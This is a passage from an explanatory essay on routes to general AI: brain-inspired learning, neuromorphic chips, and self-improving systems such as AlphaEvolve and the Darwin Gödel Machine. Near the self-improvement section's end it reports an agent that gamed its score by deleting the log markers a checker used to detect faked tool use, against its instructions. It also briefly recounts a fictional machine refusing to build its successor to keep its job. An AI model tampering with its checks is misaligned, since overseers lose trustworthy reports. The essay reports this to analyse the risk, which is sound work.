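Byrnes replied that people born blind, and even people who are deafblind, are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that require the senses they lack. This is a strong objection, because if vision supplied most of the data that makes people intelligent, being born blind should impair intelligence far more than it does.

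Another reply is that evolution also counts as training, so a child does not start from nothing. Prior knowledge clearly matters. Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 that people finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but needed over 20 minutes when the researchers disguised its ladders, monsters and other familiar objects. The players had relied on assumptions about such objects, although they could have learned most of these in their own lifetimes.

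The size of the genome limits how much information evolution can have built into the brain. The genome's three billion base pairs hold two bits each, or 6 billion bits in total, while the brain has around 150 trillion synapses. Even if the entire genome described the brain, it would supply only one bit for every 25,000 synapses. Evolution therefore could have stored learning rules, a wiring plan and a list of rewards, but not anything like a trained network's weights. As Patel pointed out to Marblestone, a reward function can be a single line of code, so a thousand of them would take up little room.

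The evolution argument is less discouraging for people who want to copy the brain, because the learning rules and rewards that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find are compact. Engineers who can work them out by studying the brain would not have to repeat the search. If they can't, they will need another way to find equally good ones.

The brain's size may also help, because larger networks generally need less data to reach a given error. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) re-analysed an influential DeepMind study and fitted this scaling law:

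error = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The last term is about 1.9 for the child's 100 million words, or 200 million tokens, and 0.03 for 15 trillion tokens. Making N larger shrinks only the middle term, so according to this formula even an infinitely large model could not make up for having so little text. Nobody has tested the formula at anything like the brain's combination of size and data, but it does not support the idea that size alone explains the gap.

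Small, well-defined worlds show how much progress engineers have made. A standard test allows a program about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. *Bigger, Better, Faster*, by Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, reports superhuman overall performance, achieved partly by enlarging the network. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. Its average score is 2.43 times the human baseline, but it beats people on only 15 of the games. In *Private Eye*, which requires long exploration between rewards, it scores 100, while a person scores about 70,000.

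Programs like EfficientZero V2 use model-based reinforcement learning, in which they learn to predict the consequences of actions and then learn from both imagined and real experience. The brain probably does something similar, and the sample-efficiency essay concludes that this method, combined with larger models, better rewards and synthetic data, could close most of the remaining gap, though it would require more computation for each real example. Byrnes objects to counting only real experience. The game-playing program AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself, and he considers that number important even if the program could have imagined nearly all of them, because a person playing chess in their head is not learning from the outside world at the same time.

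AI systems are often compared with teenagers, who learn to drive in about 30 hours but have 18 years of other experience behind them. For a fairer comparison, Byrnes would let an AI system spend 18 years' worth of time in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books before its 30 hours on the road. Byrnes argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could then drive as well as a person, because otherwise someone would have built self-driving cars that way. The essay puts the chance at 60% that a much larger EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience, which is still far more than 30 hours.

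### Learning after training

Developers normally fix a language model's weights before they release it. The model can use the text in its context window, the amount it can take in at once, but doing so does not change the weights. People have no such division between training and use. If developers keep training a model on new material, it may lose older skills.

Researchers disagree on how serious the lack of continual learning is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel called it a "huge huge problem" and that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might be easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that models' written notes and longer context windows will become a useful substitute for continual learning over 2026 and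 2027.

In a March 2026 discussion of his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes used a thought experiment to argue that notes will not be enough. In it, a language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks to read. Each concept builds on earlier ones, so a reader who doesn't understand matrices can't understand eigenvectors. A student's brain changes as she reads, which lets her use what she learned in the early chapters to understand the later ones. The model, however, starts each token with the same weights and has only a fixed number of layers in which to make sense of the page. Its own notes are more text that it doesn't understand. Byrnes predicts that it would fail to solve tricky problems that go beyond the textbooks.

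A commenter replied that models could write explanations suited to themselves. A network can use earlier text when it processes each new token, so a good summary of matrices might let the early layers represent the idea quickly and leave later layers free to work on eigenvectors. Reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing such summaries. Another commenter pointed to a February 2026 system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, in which one network reads a document and immediately generates changes to another network's weights. Byrnes did not accept this as real continual learning.

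The thought experiment is testable, although removing linear algebra from trillions of words of training text would take a lot of work. Success at research mathematics would not settle the question, because the models that achieve it were trained on text that covers linear algebra.

### Which came first

Supporters of brain-inspired AI can point to three methods that work. The clearest example is the convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns all over an image and combines them into larger ones. Kunihiko Fukushima based a 1980 forerunner on Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained such networks with backpropagation in 1989.

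The history of temporal-difference learning is less straightforward. In this method a program learns to predict future reward by comparing successive predictions:

surprise = reward received + γ × (new prediction) − (old prediction)

The number γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The program raises its old prediction if the surprise is positive and lowers it if the surprise is negative. Richard Sutton drew on psychologists' theories of animal learning when he formalised the method in 1988. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the activity of dopamine neurons closely matched the surprise term.

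Replay, in which an agent learns again from stored experiences, also came partly from AI research. Long-Ji Lin described it for computer programs in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published recordings of rats' brains replaying the day's activity during sleep. DeepMind combined replay with reinforcement learning in its 2013 Atari program, which Marblestone describes as perhaps the high point of optimism about brain-inspired AI.

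AI has influenced neuroscience since then. *Bio-inspired AI* (Dehghani and Levin, 2024) describes how Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained convolutional networks to recognise objects and found that the networks predicted neural responses in the macaque visual system. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues found signs that dopamine neurons represent a range of possible rewards, three years after AI researchers published an algorithm that does so. The design of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, drew little on the brain.

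Patel raised the objection with Marblestone that, although neuroscience gave AI the idea of the artificial neuron, engineers have since tended to find a method that works before neuroscientists notice something like it in the brain. If that pattern holds, studying the brain may confirm useful principles without supplying new ones.

Marblestone answered that AI's success is a reason to think its concepts suit the brain. Convolutional networks predict activity in the visual system about as well as any model neuroscientists have devised on their own. A wiring diagram could then help decide between candidate learning rules and show how many kinds of training signal a brain uses. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki disagrees and thinks researchers need to find new concepts by starting from the brain. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, goes further than Marblestone. His first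 requirement for a theory of the cortex is that it approximate a general-purpose algorithm known to scale to human-level intelligence.

This reply explains why AI is useful to neuroscience better than it explains why neuroscience is useful to AI. Marblestone's stronger argument is that engineers have barely explored complex training signals, so the brain may hold answers they haven't found. He wants to map a whole mouse brain, a human steering subsystem and the brains of several other mammals, which would cost hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars. He accepts that the results would come too late to matter if AGI arrives within a few years, but he estimates that it is closer to ten years away.

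Byrnes's version avoids the objection because he counts AGI as brain-like whether engineers copy the brain's algorithms or reinvent them. That also makes his claim less useful as advice. If engineers are likely to reinvent the algorithms anyway, AGI could turn out brain-like without anyone learning much from the brain.

### A brain-inspired puzzle solver

In a prominent 2025 test of a brain-inspired design, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence based their *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* on the idea that some brain regions work slowly on abstract plans while others handle details quickly. One module updates slowly and guides a faster one, and the two repeat the cycle until they reach an answer. The team trained the network, which has only 27 million parameters, on about 1,000 examples per task. They reported a score of 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out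 a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. That was higher than the scores of some far larger language models.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, repeated the test on hidden puzzles in August 2025 and measured 32%, still impressive for such a small model. It then removed parts of the design to see which mattered. An ordinary transformer of similar size scored within about five percentage points of the two modules it replaced. Much of the benefit came from an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back in to improve it, and from training on the example pairs from the test puzzles.

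Two months later Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the hierarchy and its biological justification. Her *Less is More* describes a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer. The network scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Repeated revision may well resemble something brains do, but these results give no reason to credit the hierarchy that Wang's team had taken from neuroscience.

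World models have a better record, though they imitate the brain only loosely. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues released in 2025, learned to predict the video game *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised inside its own predictions, without training in the game itself. It learned to collect diamonds, a task that takes thousands of steps. An earlier approach that copied human players used 100 times as much data and did worse.

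### Chips that compute with spikes

Neuromorphic chips copy the brain in hardware. Each core simulates a group of spiking neurons, much like those in the fly model, and stores their connections. When a neuron fires, the chip sends a short message to the neurons it connects to. Cores that receive no messages do almost no work. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, usually has to fetch a model's weights from separate memory, which takes a lot of energy.

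The energy savings can be large. IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip simulates a million neurons on about 70 milliwatts. In 2018 Peter Blouw and colleagues ran a small network that detects a spoken phrase on Intel's Loihi chip. It used roughly 100 times less energy per clip than a GPU, but only about five times less than a low-power chip designed for such jobs. Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel reported in 2021 that conventional feedforward networks gained little or nothing from Loihi, and that the large gains came from networks designed around spikes and sparse activity. The advantage has so far been smaller for language models. Steven Abreu and colleagues (2025) adapted one with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2 and estimated that it used half as much energy as comparable transformers on a small GPU and ran up to three times as fast.

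Large data centres have a way of avoiding much of the GPU's disadvantage. They process requests from many users in a batch, so that one trip to memory serves them all. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token as roughly

E = m + k / b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy needed to load the weights and m is the extra energy for each request. With one user, the full cost of loading falls on that user's tokens. With 100, each bears a hundredth of it.

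A brain uses about 20 watts, and people speak about 200 words a minute, which works out at 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp found that language models on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips typically use less, which challenges the usual claim that brains are far more efficient. The comparison counts all of the brain's energy use toward speech, including what it spends on seeing and keeping the body alive, but it shows that a neuromorphic chip has to beat a GPU running a full batch, which is when the GPU is most efficient.

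Spiking networks are also hard to train, because backpropagation relies on small changes in a weight producing small changes in the output, and a neuron either spikes or doesn't. Researchers can work around this with approximations, but GPUs already run backpropagation well, and nearly all AI software is built around it.

The brain's advantage over AI hardware is clearer in memory and learning. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times the capacity of the largest AI chip in his survey. A human body uses about 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years, roughly the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters. He therefore recommends that neuromorphic engineers concentrate on cheap, dense memory and on learning during use, and leave faster arithmetic to the chip industry.

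Those advantages could be decisive for robots and portable devices, but Byrnes sees no sign that AGI will depend on them. A computer 10,000 times less efficient than the brain would draw 200 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost $16 an hour to run, close to the break-even point he gives for his local minimum wage.

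## The case for algorithms that improve themselves

The proposals so far rely on people to design the AI, whether by scanning a brain, working out its learning rules or laying out a chip. Supporters of the self-improving route would give that job to a machine. They argue that designing AI is intellectual work, so a machine good enough at intellectual work could design its own successor.

The British statistician Irving John Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". People would have to build only the first machine, provided it was docile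 enough to tell them how to control it.

Good also considered an objection from a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He replied that the machine could keep its job and improve itself gradually by adding new equipment.

Good thought self-improvement was compatible with imitating the brain. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits, and its teachers to instruct it much as they would a child. Machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. His argument is about what happens after the first machine exists, so that machine has to come from some other route.

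It also leaves open how much each generation gains. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) recounts how the philosopher David Chalmers made the missing assumption explicit. An increase in intelligence has to bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. This assumption can fail. Yampolskiy imagines a program that speeds up other programs and is run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more it would find nothing left to improve. Its total gain would be about 24%, while a program that gained 20% every time would be about six times as fast after ten passes. The program gets stuck because running faster doesn't make it better at finding improvements.

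Yampolskiy therefore reserves "recursive self-improvement" for software that gets better at getting better. He knew of no working example in 2015.

### Starting from a seed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, proposed starting with a much less capable machine than Good's, which already had to be better than any human designer. In a mailing-list message titled *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed the term "seed AI" as his own and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The LessWrong entry *Seed AI*, on the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, adds that the program would probably begin with minimal intelligence and reach human level over many rewrites.

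Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, explained why a weak start might be enough. He called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template". Evolution has no foresight, so each part of the brain had to be useful when it first appeared, and almost all of the mind's complexity accumulated before any general intelligence existed to help build it. A programmer can plan several parts that only work together and, once the system has any intelligence, can use it to help build the rest.

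He did not expect the seed to be simple, because he thought intelligence depended on many specialised subsystems. He blamed AI's earlier failures on the search for a single principle. The closest thing he had to a precedent was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat whose rules of thumb could modify themselves. Its results were controversial and may have been mildly exaggerated, and hardly anyone reused the design.

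### Proof before every change

A program that rewrites its own code can break itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed one that changes its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The machine begins with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, whatever its designers know about its surroundings, and a utility function, which is the quantity the machine should maximise. A typical choice is

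u = expected value of r(now) + … + r(T)

where r(t) is the reward at time t and T is the end of the machine's life.

The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove, for each one, that making the rewrite now gives a higher u than leaving the code as it is. Once it finds a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. If a rewrite would double the speed of one subroutine, for example, the searcher only has to prove that the time saved over the machine's life outweighs the time the change takes. It doesn't have to calculate u for either version.

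"Leaving the code as it is" includes continuing to search, so before a small improvement is accepted, the proof has already taken account of every better rewrite that the search might find later. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the original proof searcher.

The machine cannot adopt real improvements that are unprovable, and Gödel's work implies that some truths will always be unprovable. Schmidhuber replied that humans could not do much about those either. But people can do more than he suggested, because they regularly adopt new methods that worked in a trial, without waiting for a proof.

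Search time is a bigger problem. The initial searcher tests short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with its length. In a language with K instructions, a program of length L gets a share of about K^(−L), so

search time ≈ f × K^L

where f is the number of steps the right program needs. Take 10 instructions, a program 20 instructions long and a million steps. The search then takes 10²⁶ steps, or about 3,000 years at 10¹⁵ steps per second. Schmidhuber could still describe the search as having the best possible order of complexity, because K^L does not grow with the difficulty of the task and theorists ignore constant factors. The machine could in principle rewrite its searcher to reduce that factor, but it would have to find the proof first.

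A further difficulty is that nobody can derive from axioms whether certain changes will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent, a language model connected to tools for reading, editing and running code. Adding a tool that runs tests may confuse the agent if its model learned to work differently, even though the tool looks useful. The practical way to find out whether it helps is to try it.

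### Searching as evolution searched

Evolution also works by trial, and it produced the human brain without proofs. In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) used evolution as the model for an "AI-generating algorithm", which would start from something simple and learn everything needed to produce general AI.

Clune contrasted this approach with the usual "manual" one, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and later combine them. He listed more than 50 candidate blocks and noted that nobody knows how many are still missing. The most ambitious attempts to combine them had used about six to thirteen, and researchers could not establish what each one contributed.

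Clune's main evidence was the history of machine learning. Researchers first programmed computer vision by hand, then designed features such as edge detectors and let the machine learn how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computation to let the machine learn the whole system, which worked better. Clune expected hand-designed learning systems to be replaced by learned ones in the same way, and he divided the work into three searches.

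The first search is for network architectures, and the second is for learning rules. In some versions, an outer program adjusts a network over many generations, and within each generation the network has to learn new tasks. One such search by Clune's group produced a network that learned 600 tasks in sequence and forgot much less than networks usually do when trained on new material. The network could switch its own learning on and off in different places, an idea based on the chemical signals that regulate learning in brains.

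Clune thought the third search, for environments to learn in, would be the hardest. A program that plays Go against itself gets a stronger opponent as it improves, but playing Go will not teach it to drive or write poetry. Rewarding intelligence directly would not work either. Selecting bacteria by IQ score, for example, would achieve nothing because every bacterium scores zero. A reward can also lead a search towards a dead end. Engineers paid to heat food faster would not have invented the microwave oven, which came out of radar research. Clune's group therefore built POET, which generates obstacle courses for simulated walkers, discards those too easy or too hard, and moves walkers between courses in case a skill learned on one helps on another.

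An AI-generating algorithm imitates evolution and requires no measurements of any brain. Brain-inspired researchers want to measure the learning rules and rewards that evolution produced in animals, whereas Clune would run a new search for rules that work equally well. He called this the only approach certain to work, because it already has. But evolution used what he described as unfathomable amounts of computation, so its success shows only that a large enough search can work. Whether anyone can run such a search depends on finding shortcuts that reduce the computation.

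Clune thought, with high uncertainty, that his path was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first. One trend he relied on has since looked weaker. By 2019 automated searches had produced record-setting networks for image recognition, but developers later built language models on the transformer, which people designed.

### AlphaEvolve

Language models provided a shortcut for evolutionary search. Older versions changed code at random, and most of the changes broke it. A language model can instead suggest changes that a programmer might make.

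AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses its Gemini models this way. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores attempted solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop in which Gemini modifies some of the better programs found so far, the evaluator runs and scores the results, and the best ones are used in the next round. Gemini's weights and the evaluator stay the same during a run.

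Some of the problems came from Google's own computing system. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a scheduling rule found this way recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made one heavily used routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini therefore helped speed up the training of Gemini, which is the kind of loop Good described.

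The self-improvement loop is still weak. A 23% speed-up that saves only 1% overall implies that the routine took up about a twentieth of training time. Halving the training time would take about 69 improvements of 1% each, and later ones would probably be harder to find.

AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, and Google accepted the new circuit only after checking that it still gave correct results. Google DeepMind (2026) reported a year later that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of those chips. It had also taken two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, a job that previously took people months.

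Mathematics suits these algorithms because answers can be scored exactly. AlphaEvolve worked on more than 50 open problems, matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve edited an optimisation program that takes about five hours to run. A separate program then recalculated the result in exact arithmetic, so that rounding errors could not produce a false record.

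The amount of human work AlphaEvolve requires varies. Google DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes scientists who spent many months discovering unstated constraints in their own problems and adjusting the scoring until AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves the programs it is given. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu, Clune and others built, applies the method to its own code. It keeps Schmidhuber's aim of a system that rewrites itself, but it tests whether a change helps instead of requiring a proof.

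It started from a simple coding agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from Python projects. One cycle goes as follows.

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers have a better chance, and so do agents with few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
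2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes one new feature. It might notice, for example, that its editing tool can only replace whole files, and propose a tool that replaces a chosen piece of text.
3. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task, with its own code as the software to change. The modified copy is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it solves more than 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two agents so far, it attempts another 140.
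5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise the program discards it.

After 80 cycles, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20%. A score based on 200 tasks varies randomly by only a few percentage points, so luck cannot explain the gain. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

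Zhang and colleagues also tested which parts of the design mattered. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that better agents were also better at improving agents. Progress also suffered without the archive, when each new version had to build on the last. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, and a program that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

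The headline result is less impressive because the agent started out weak. In 2024, Anthropic had reported 49% on the full benchmark with the same model, using a simple agent that also had only a command tool and an editing tool. Two weeks of self-improvement therefore brought the agent roughly level with a simple one that people had already written, though it improved without anyone telling it what was wrong.

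### Learning rules and weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine does not change the learning method that produced its model. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a search to find such a method. They replaced hand-written formulas, such as the one for temporal-difference learning, with a small network that takes an agent's predictions, actions and subsequent rewards and outputs targets for the agent to move towards.

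Many agents used the rule to learn Atari games, and an outer program repeatedly adjusted the rule in whatever direction would have earned them more reward. The resulting rule beat the leading hand-designed rules on 57 Atari games, and it beat strong existing methods on other games not used in the search. People still chose the games and the outer program's learning method, and backpropagation still moved the agents towards their targets. But this is a clear success for Clune's second search. It also bears on the brain-based route, because Marblestone had argued that AI researchers neglect training signals and could find better ones in the brain, and this search found better ones without drawing on neuroscience.

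Other systems change a language model's weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model read a passage and write notes on its implications. A standard training program then adjusted the model's weights to fit the notes, and the model had to answer questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for writing notes that led to better answers. After this, the model answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone and 46.3% after training on notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. The architecture, the training program and the questions remained fixed.

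Newer versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine let the system change more of itself. The original could not alter the archive or how it picked parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own. Its developers had found that an agent's own score poorly predicts its descendants' performance. They reported that their method produced better coding agents than the original and used less computing time.

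*Hyperagents*, published in 2026 by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, describes agents that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. In the original, the instructions for analysing the logs and proposing a feature were fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits the hyperagent approach with gains across different domains. Self-modification of this kind comes closer to what Yampolskiy meant by getting better at getting better, though people still choose the tasks and the underlying model.

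### The model underneath

The obvious objection is that most of these systems rewrite the code around a model but not the model itself. If the model holds most of the intelligence, improvement will stop once the surrounding code makes full use of it, much as Yampolskiy's program ran out of ways to speed itself up. Anthropic's 49% result supports this reading of the Darwin Gödel Machine because it shows that the model could already do about that well.

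Zhang and colleagues accept that the model limits their system. Their best reply is that the improvements carry over to other models. When they replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. A better model therefore helped little without better surrounding code, and the system did not have to rediscover that code for each model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions could also rewrite their own training scripts, which they left out because training a model is expensive.

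The other systems show that a self-improvement loop can extend to the model itself and its training. AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training, Oh's team found a new learning rule, and Zweiger's model changed its own weights. But each handles only one part of the work. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), a July article in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, reported that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself. How far companies have already automated AI research and whether such a loop would speed up or slow down over time are separate questions.

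Zitong Yang, who completed a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford in 2026 before moving to OpenAI, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. A truly self-improving system could be told only to develop a superintelligence and work out the smaller tasks itself. Clune was more optimistic and put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. He has a stake in the answer because he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build such AI.

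### What an automatic score rewards

All these systems need a way to tell whether a change helped, and the clearest successes come where a computer can check this. Yang considers verification the real gap. If an AI can't tell whether its latest version is any good, self-improvement may stop after one round.

Even when the score is reliable, people can misjudge what the search has discovered. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on mathematical and programming problems. The most common change was to adjust a number in the code. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. Each run lasted 100 rounds, but the winning program was typically only four to six generations from the starting one, so most of the effort went into branches that did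 not lead to the winning program.

On the programming problems, the systems improved their programs against a public score, and the researchers then rescored the programs on private tests. For two of the four systems, gains in the public score did not carry over to the private tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

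These results are a good reason to distrust a rising score on its own, but they are weaker evidence against the route as a whole. Nearly all mutations in natural evolution bring no benefit either, and Pelleriti and colleagues found that changes to a program's structure, though less common than changes to its numbers, were among the most likely to help. A builder can also hold back a second test, as they did, or require an exact check, as in the matrix multiplication work.

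Some goals in AI research suit this method because they are easy to measure, such as faster training and lower prediction error on unseen text. It is much harder to score whether a research direction is promising, or whether a system has become more generally intelligent. Clune's answer was to keep collecting varied skills that might turn out to be useful, instead of aiming directly at intelligence. POET did this for simulated walkers, but nobody has shown that the approach scales to AGI.

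### Gains that cost something elsewhere

An improvement on one test may also make a system worse at other things. Yampolskiy thought this made it hard to say whether a new version of a general-purpose program is an improvement. Zweiger's model, for example, became worse at answering questions about earlier passages as it updated its weights for new ones.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains carried over better to other tasks. An agent evolved only on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. An agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a smaller gain over the starting agent's 20.0%. When Zhang and colleagues evolved an agent only on Python exercises, it did slightly better in Python and worse in other languages than one evolved on all the languages. It still did much better than the starting agent in languages it had not been tested on during evolution.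 These are all programming tasks, so they do not show what happens to unrelated abilities, though this system was less at risk of losing those because the model's weights never changed.

Broader tests would catch more of the damage, but a self-modifying program may interfere with the tests. Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, reported a side experiment that rewarded agents for not pretending to have used a tool. The scoring code used special markers in the logs to detect the pretence. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which its instructions prohibited.

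Schmidhuber's design guards against this because a Gödel machine can replace its utility function only after proving that the new one is better by the old one's standard. A system that relies on tests has no such guarantee, so Zhang and colleagues suggest giving it a part that it cannot modify, which would evaluate the rest of the system and halt it if necessary. The system could then never improve that part, so people would have to keep improving it.

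## The hardware argument, and the reply that software is the bottleneck

An emulated brain, a brain-like learner and a program that rewrites itself would all need powerful computers. Some forecasters have treated hardware as the main obstacle. They argue that once computers as powerful as a brain are cheap, someone will soon work out what to run on them. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) states the argument as follows:

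1. Hardware will keep improving exponentially, so more processing power than a human brain has will become inexpensive within several decades.
2. If such power is inexpensive, researchers will probably develop software with broadly human-level abilities within another two decades.
3. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg set out the argument to examine it. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of their conference talk, Sandberg (2010) allowed 30 years for the second step instead of 20, which suggests how rough the interval is. He found the first premise fairly plausible. He noted that critics usually attack the second, because someone can own a fast computer without knowing how to make it think.

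### Why cheap computers might bring the software

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his version of the hardware argument on the history of his own field. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he measured computer speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and compared it with what robots could see. Programs could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, track complicated grey patches at 10, and follow a road at 100. General computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers had less money to spend on each machine, and their programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Moravec blamed this for the field's slow progress. After 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, and speech recognition and cross-country driving began to work.

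He also expected software to follow, because learning programs on faster computers could replace some hand programming. On slow computers, carefully hand-written programs worked best. Faster computers could run learning programs, which adjusted far more settings than a programmer could manage. In the late 1980s, programs that read printed text on 10-MIPS computers relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs learned unusual typefaces from examples.

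Moravec put the brain at 100 million MIPS and expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. He thought AI had to wait for cheap machines, because nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to build one artificial person when there were millions of real ones. He was wrong about that. Companies now spend far more than $20 million training a single model, because they can sell the use of many copies.

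In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held the opposite view. McCarthy thought that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that AI lacked theoretical breakthroughs, and he joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Shulman and Sandberg also listed Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, among the argument's supporters, but his article doesn't fit the argument well. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, called a general theory of problem solving the most critical bottleneck. The theory would have to cover how a machine learns, invents concepts and stores what it reads in a useful form. He thought developing it might take one to 50 years, most likely two to 25. Machines that could improve themselves and read ordinary English might follow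 five to ten years later, and human-level problem solving in fields such as mathematics a few years after that. He complained that commercial AI was drawing bright graduate students away from theory.

Hardware matters most in the later part of his forecast. Solomonoff guessed that a computer with the power of a brain would cost $10 million in 1985 and that the price would halve every four years. Ten thousand of them, roughly enough to match the world's computer scientists, would then cost $100 million by 2025. From that point he used two equations:

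dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on new machines. In the first equation, spending adds machines to the community, and in the second, a larger community makes computers improve faster. Setting A to 0.173 reproduces the four-year halving of prices when c is 1. If $10 million a year goes into new machines, R is 0.1 and c becomes infinite after about 11 years. Solomonoff took the infinity to mean that the equations would break down, but he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

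The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected the software to come from the brain. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) devotes one chapter to matching the brain's computing capacity and the next to reverse engineering its software. He predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. This version of the hardware argument depends on the biomimetic route, so it needs brain science to speed up along with chips. The simulations of worms and flies give little sign that brain science has sped up.

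### The bitter lesson

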